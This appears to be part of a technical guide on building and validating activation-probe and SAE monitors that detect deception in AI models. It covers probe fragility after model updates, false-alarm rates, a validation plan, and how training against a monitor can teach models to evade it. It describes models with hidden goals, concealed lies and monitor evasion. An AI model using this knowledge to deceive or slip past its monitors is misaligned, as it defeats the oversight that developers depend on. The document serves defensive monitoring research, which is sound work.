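Combining several kinds of evidence gives more reliable labels. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which argues that probes can catch deception that models don't put into words, describes models trained to have hidden goals. In one test, it counts a denial as deceptive only if the model has shown the hidden behaviour, a judge calls the denial a lie, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning flags it. The probe then reads the conversation without that reasoning, so it can't rely on a confession written there. However, the positive examples are all cases in which the reasoning revealed the deception.

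A model may also have no single "deception" feature. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack because its search finds good moves, though no component represents that attack. If different kinds of deception arise in different ways, a detector for one may miss the others.

### After a model update

A monitor's weights, features and threshold are based on the model that the builder tested. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how well direct probes worked after routine updates to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. These updates included quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices that a developer can later merge into the main weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

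| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The percentages are shares of 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample. Probes for personal data were the most fragile. They had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resembled them. AUROC could also understate the loss. For high-stakes conversations, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. In a smaller check, probes that read replies lost more than those that read prompts.

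The information the old probes read had usually survived the update, but in a different direction. New probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The builder runs the same prompts through both models, fits a matrix that maps the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, counting a case as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC. The average results for harmfulness and personal data returned to about their original level.

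An SAE can also become outdated when its model changes. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested published SAEs after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. When simple pruning removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 7.7%, and L0, the average number of features active per token, fell from 11.4 to 4.5. A monitor on such a model could raise fewer alerts just because its features had stopped activating. With another pruning method, Wanda, the unexplained variance rose only to 2.4%.

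Refitting the SAE to a changed model may not restore every feature. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each time on text generated by the previous version. They compared the results with versions trained on the same amount of real text. The original SAEs fitted the self-trained models increasingly badly, and in Gemma the fit was worst at the last of the three layers tested. Further SAE training mostly restored the reconstruction. In Pythia, however, classifiers that used only the best one, two or five features still did worse, while those that used every feature recovered. Gemma showed no consistent loss. Training only on a model's own output is an extreme case, and the researchers trained each sequence of models only once.

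An average over the whole dictionary can also hide a change in the feature that matters. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) finds such changes by keeping the SAE fixed and comparing its features before and after fine-tuning. A builder can make the same comparison for the monitor's own features, using labelled messages.

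### New kinds of traffic

A monitor can fail without any change to the model. For instance, classifiers that Gallifant and colleagues trained on English did clearly worse in other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. Conversations with many turns cause similar problems for probes, and Kramár and colleagues note that such conversations are also difficult for language models.

A probe with a good overall score can still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it read transcripts of Gemini agents. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 57% of the bad transcripts when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 19% when it flagged 1%.

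Those false-positive rates are for single turns, and false alerts add up over a session as they do over the tokens of a long message. If each turn has an independent 2% chance of a false alert, 45% of harmless 30-turn sessions would have at least one.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) distinguishes a good score from a useful alarm. It cites evidence that a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content, and that a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 can make an agent less successful once the detector starts to intervene. Builders who plan to stop or redirect agents should therefore test what happens after an alert as well as the detector itself.

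### Training against the monitor

Developers may try to reduce a behaviour by penalising replies that a monitor flags. Training then reinforces any change that lowers the monitor's score, whether the model stops the behaviour or continues it in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Undetected behaviour can develop this way even if the model has no information about the monitor.

Suppose a lie adds one point to the reward and an alert subtracts five. If the monitor catches 90% of lies, lying lowers the average reward by 3.5 (1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5). If it catches 10%, lying raises the average reward by 0.5. In this example, training discourages lies only if the monitor catches more than 20% of them. As training removes the lies that are easy to detect, the share of the remaining lies that the monitor catches can fall below 20%.

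*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that models lied much more after training with detectors that caught fewer lies. The study's detector caught most lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% of them raised that rate above 10%, so training at that setting would penalise many honest replies.

To test for this problem, a developer needs a measure of the behaviour that training doesn't use, such as human labels or a record of an agent's actions. If alerts fall but this measure doesn't, the monitor has become less informative. The simplest precaution is to keep the monitor out of training. Choosing among model versions by their alert rates can also favour versions whose bad behaviour the monitor misses, though this effect is weaker than that of training on every reply. A model might also try to evade a monitor, and good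 results on ordinary test cases can't rule this out.

### A validation plan for an alignment monitor

Before testing, the builder should write down which behaviour counts, what unit the monitor scores, and how many misses and false alarms are acceptable. The tests below suit a monitor that looks for an agent hiding its mistakes.

1. Hold out whole kinds of behaviour. If the training examples contain invented test results, the final test should include agents that simply leave out a failure. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception, so the builder should report recall for each kind as well as the average.
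2. Match each bad case with a harmless one. An agent that hides a failed test needs a counterpart that reports the same failure in similar words. Other harmless cases should include fiction about dishonest agents, translations, refusals and honest mistakes.
3. Run causal tests. Changing only whether the agent reports the failure shows whether the score responds to conduct. Ablating a feature tests the separate claim that it helped cause the behaviour.
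4. Measure false positives on real traffic. The sample should cover the languages, lengths and tools that the monitor will encounter, and the builder should count alerts per session if an alert stops a session. Rare behaviour requires an especially low rate.
5. Repeat the tests after every update to the model, the SAE or the system prompt. A fixed set of labelled sessions makes the versions comparable, and new sessions help reveal behaviour that the old set lacks.

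*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows why a striking feature needs such controls. GPT-2 small was asked to complete 300 sentences about one person giving something to another. A feature labelled as cryptographic keys was 56 times as active on the prompts the model failed as on those it got right. The feature was responding to "the keys", one of eight objects in the sentences, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned the keys.

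The failures were real, but the feature didn't explain them. If the feature had been harmful, ablating it should have raised accuracy on those 45 prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. A classifier on raw activations predicted failure as well as one on the 100 best features, with AUROCs of 0.929 and 0.927. Across five random seeds for generating the prompts, this feature ranked first only once. A monitor built on it would not work for sentences about other objects.

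### What a silent monitor shows

When a monitor doesn't flag a session, its score has stayed below the threshold. How much this lowers the chance that the session is bad depends on the monitor's recall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are bad, and the monitor flags 57% of them and 2% of the rest. It leaves 43 bad sessions and 9,702 harmless ones unflagged, so the chance that a session is bad falls from 1% to 0.44% if it isn't flagged. With a recall of 19% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance falls only to 0.82%.

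The behaviour may have occurred during a period without a confirmed case. If a monitor with 20% recall finds no cases in 10,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 15 sessions, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the real cases resemble those in the recall test. For a kind of behaviour that the test didn't include, recall is unknown and could be zero.

A lack of alerts can also mean that the monitor has stopped working. Operators can check for this by regularly running known bad sessions through the full system. If those sessions still raise alerts, the monitor works on familiar cases, and a lack of alerts in real traffic is evidence that such cases are rare there, but only weak evidence about unfamiliar behaviour.
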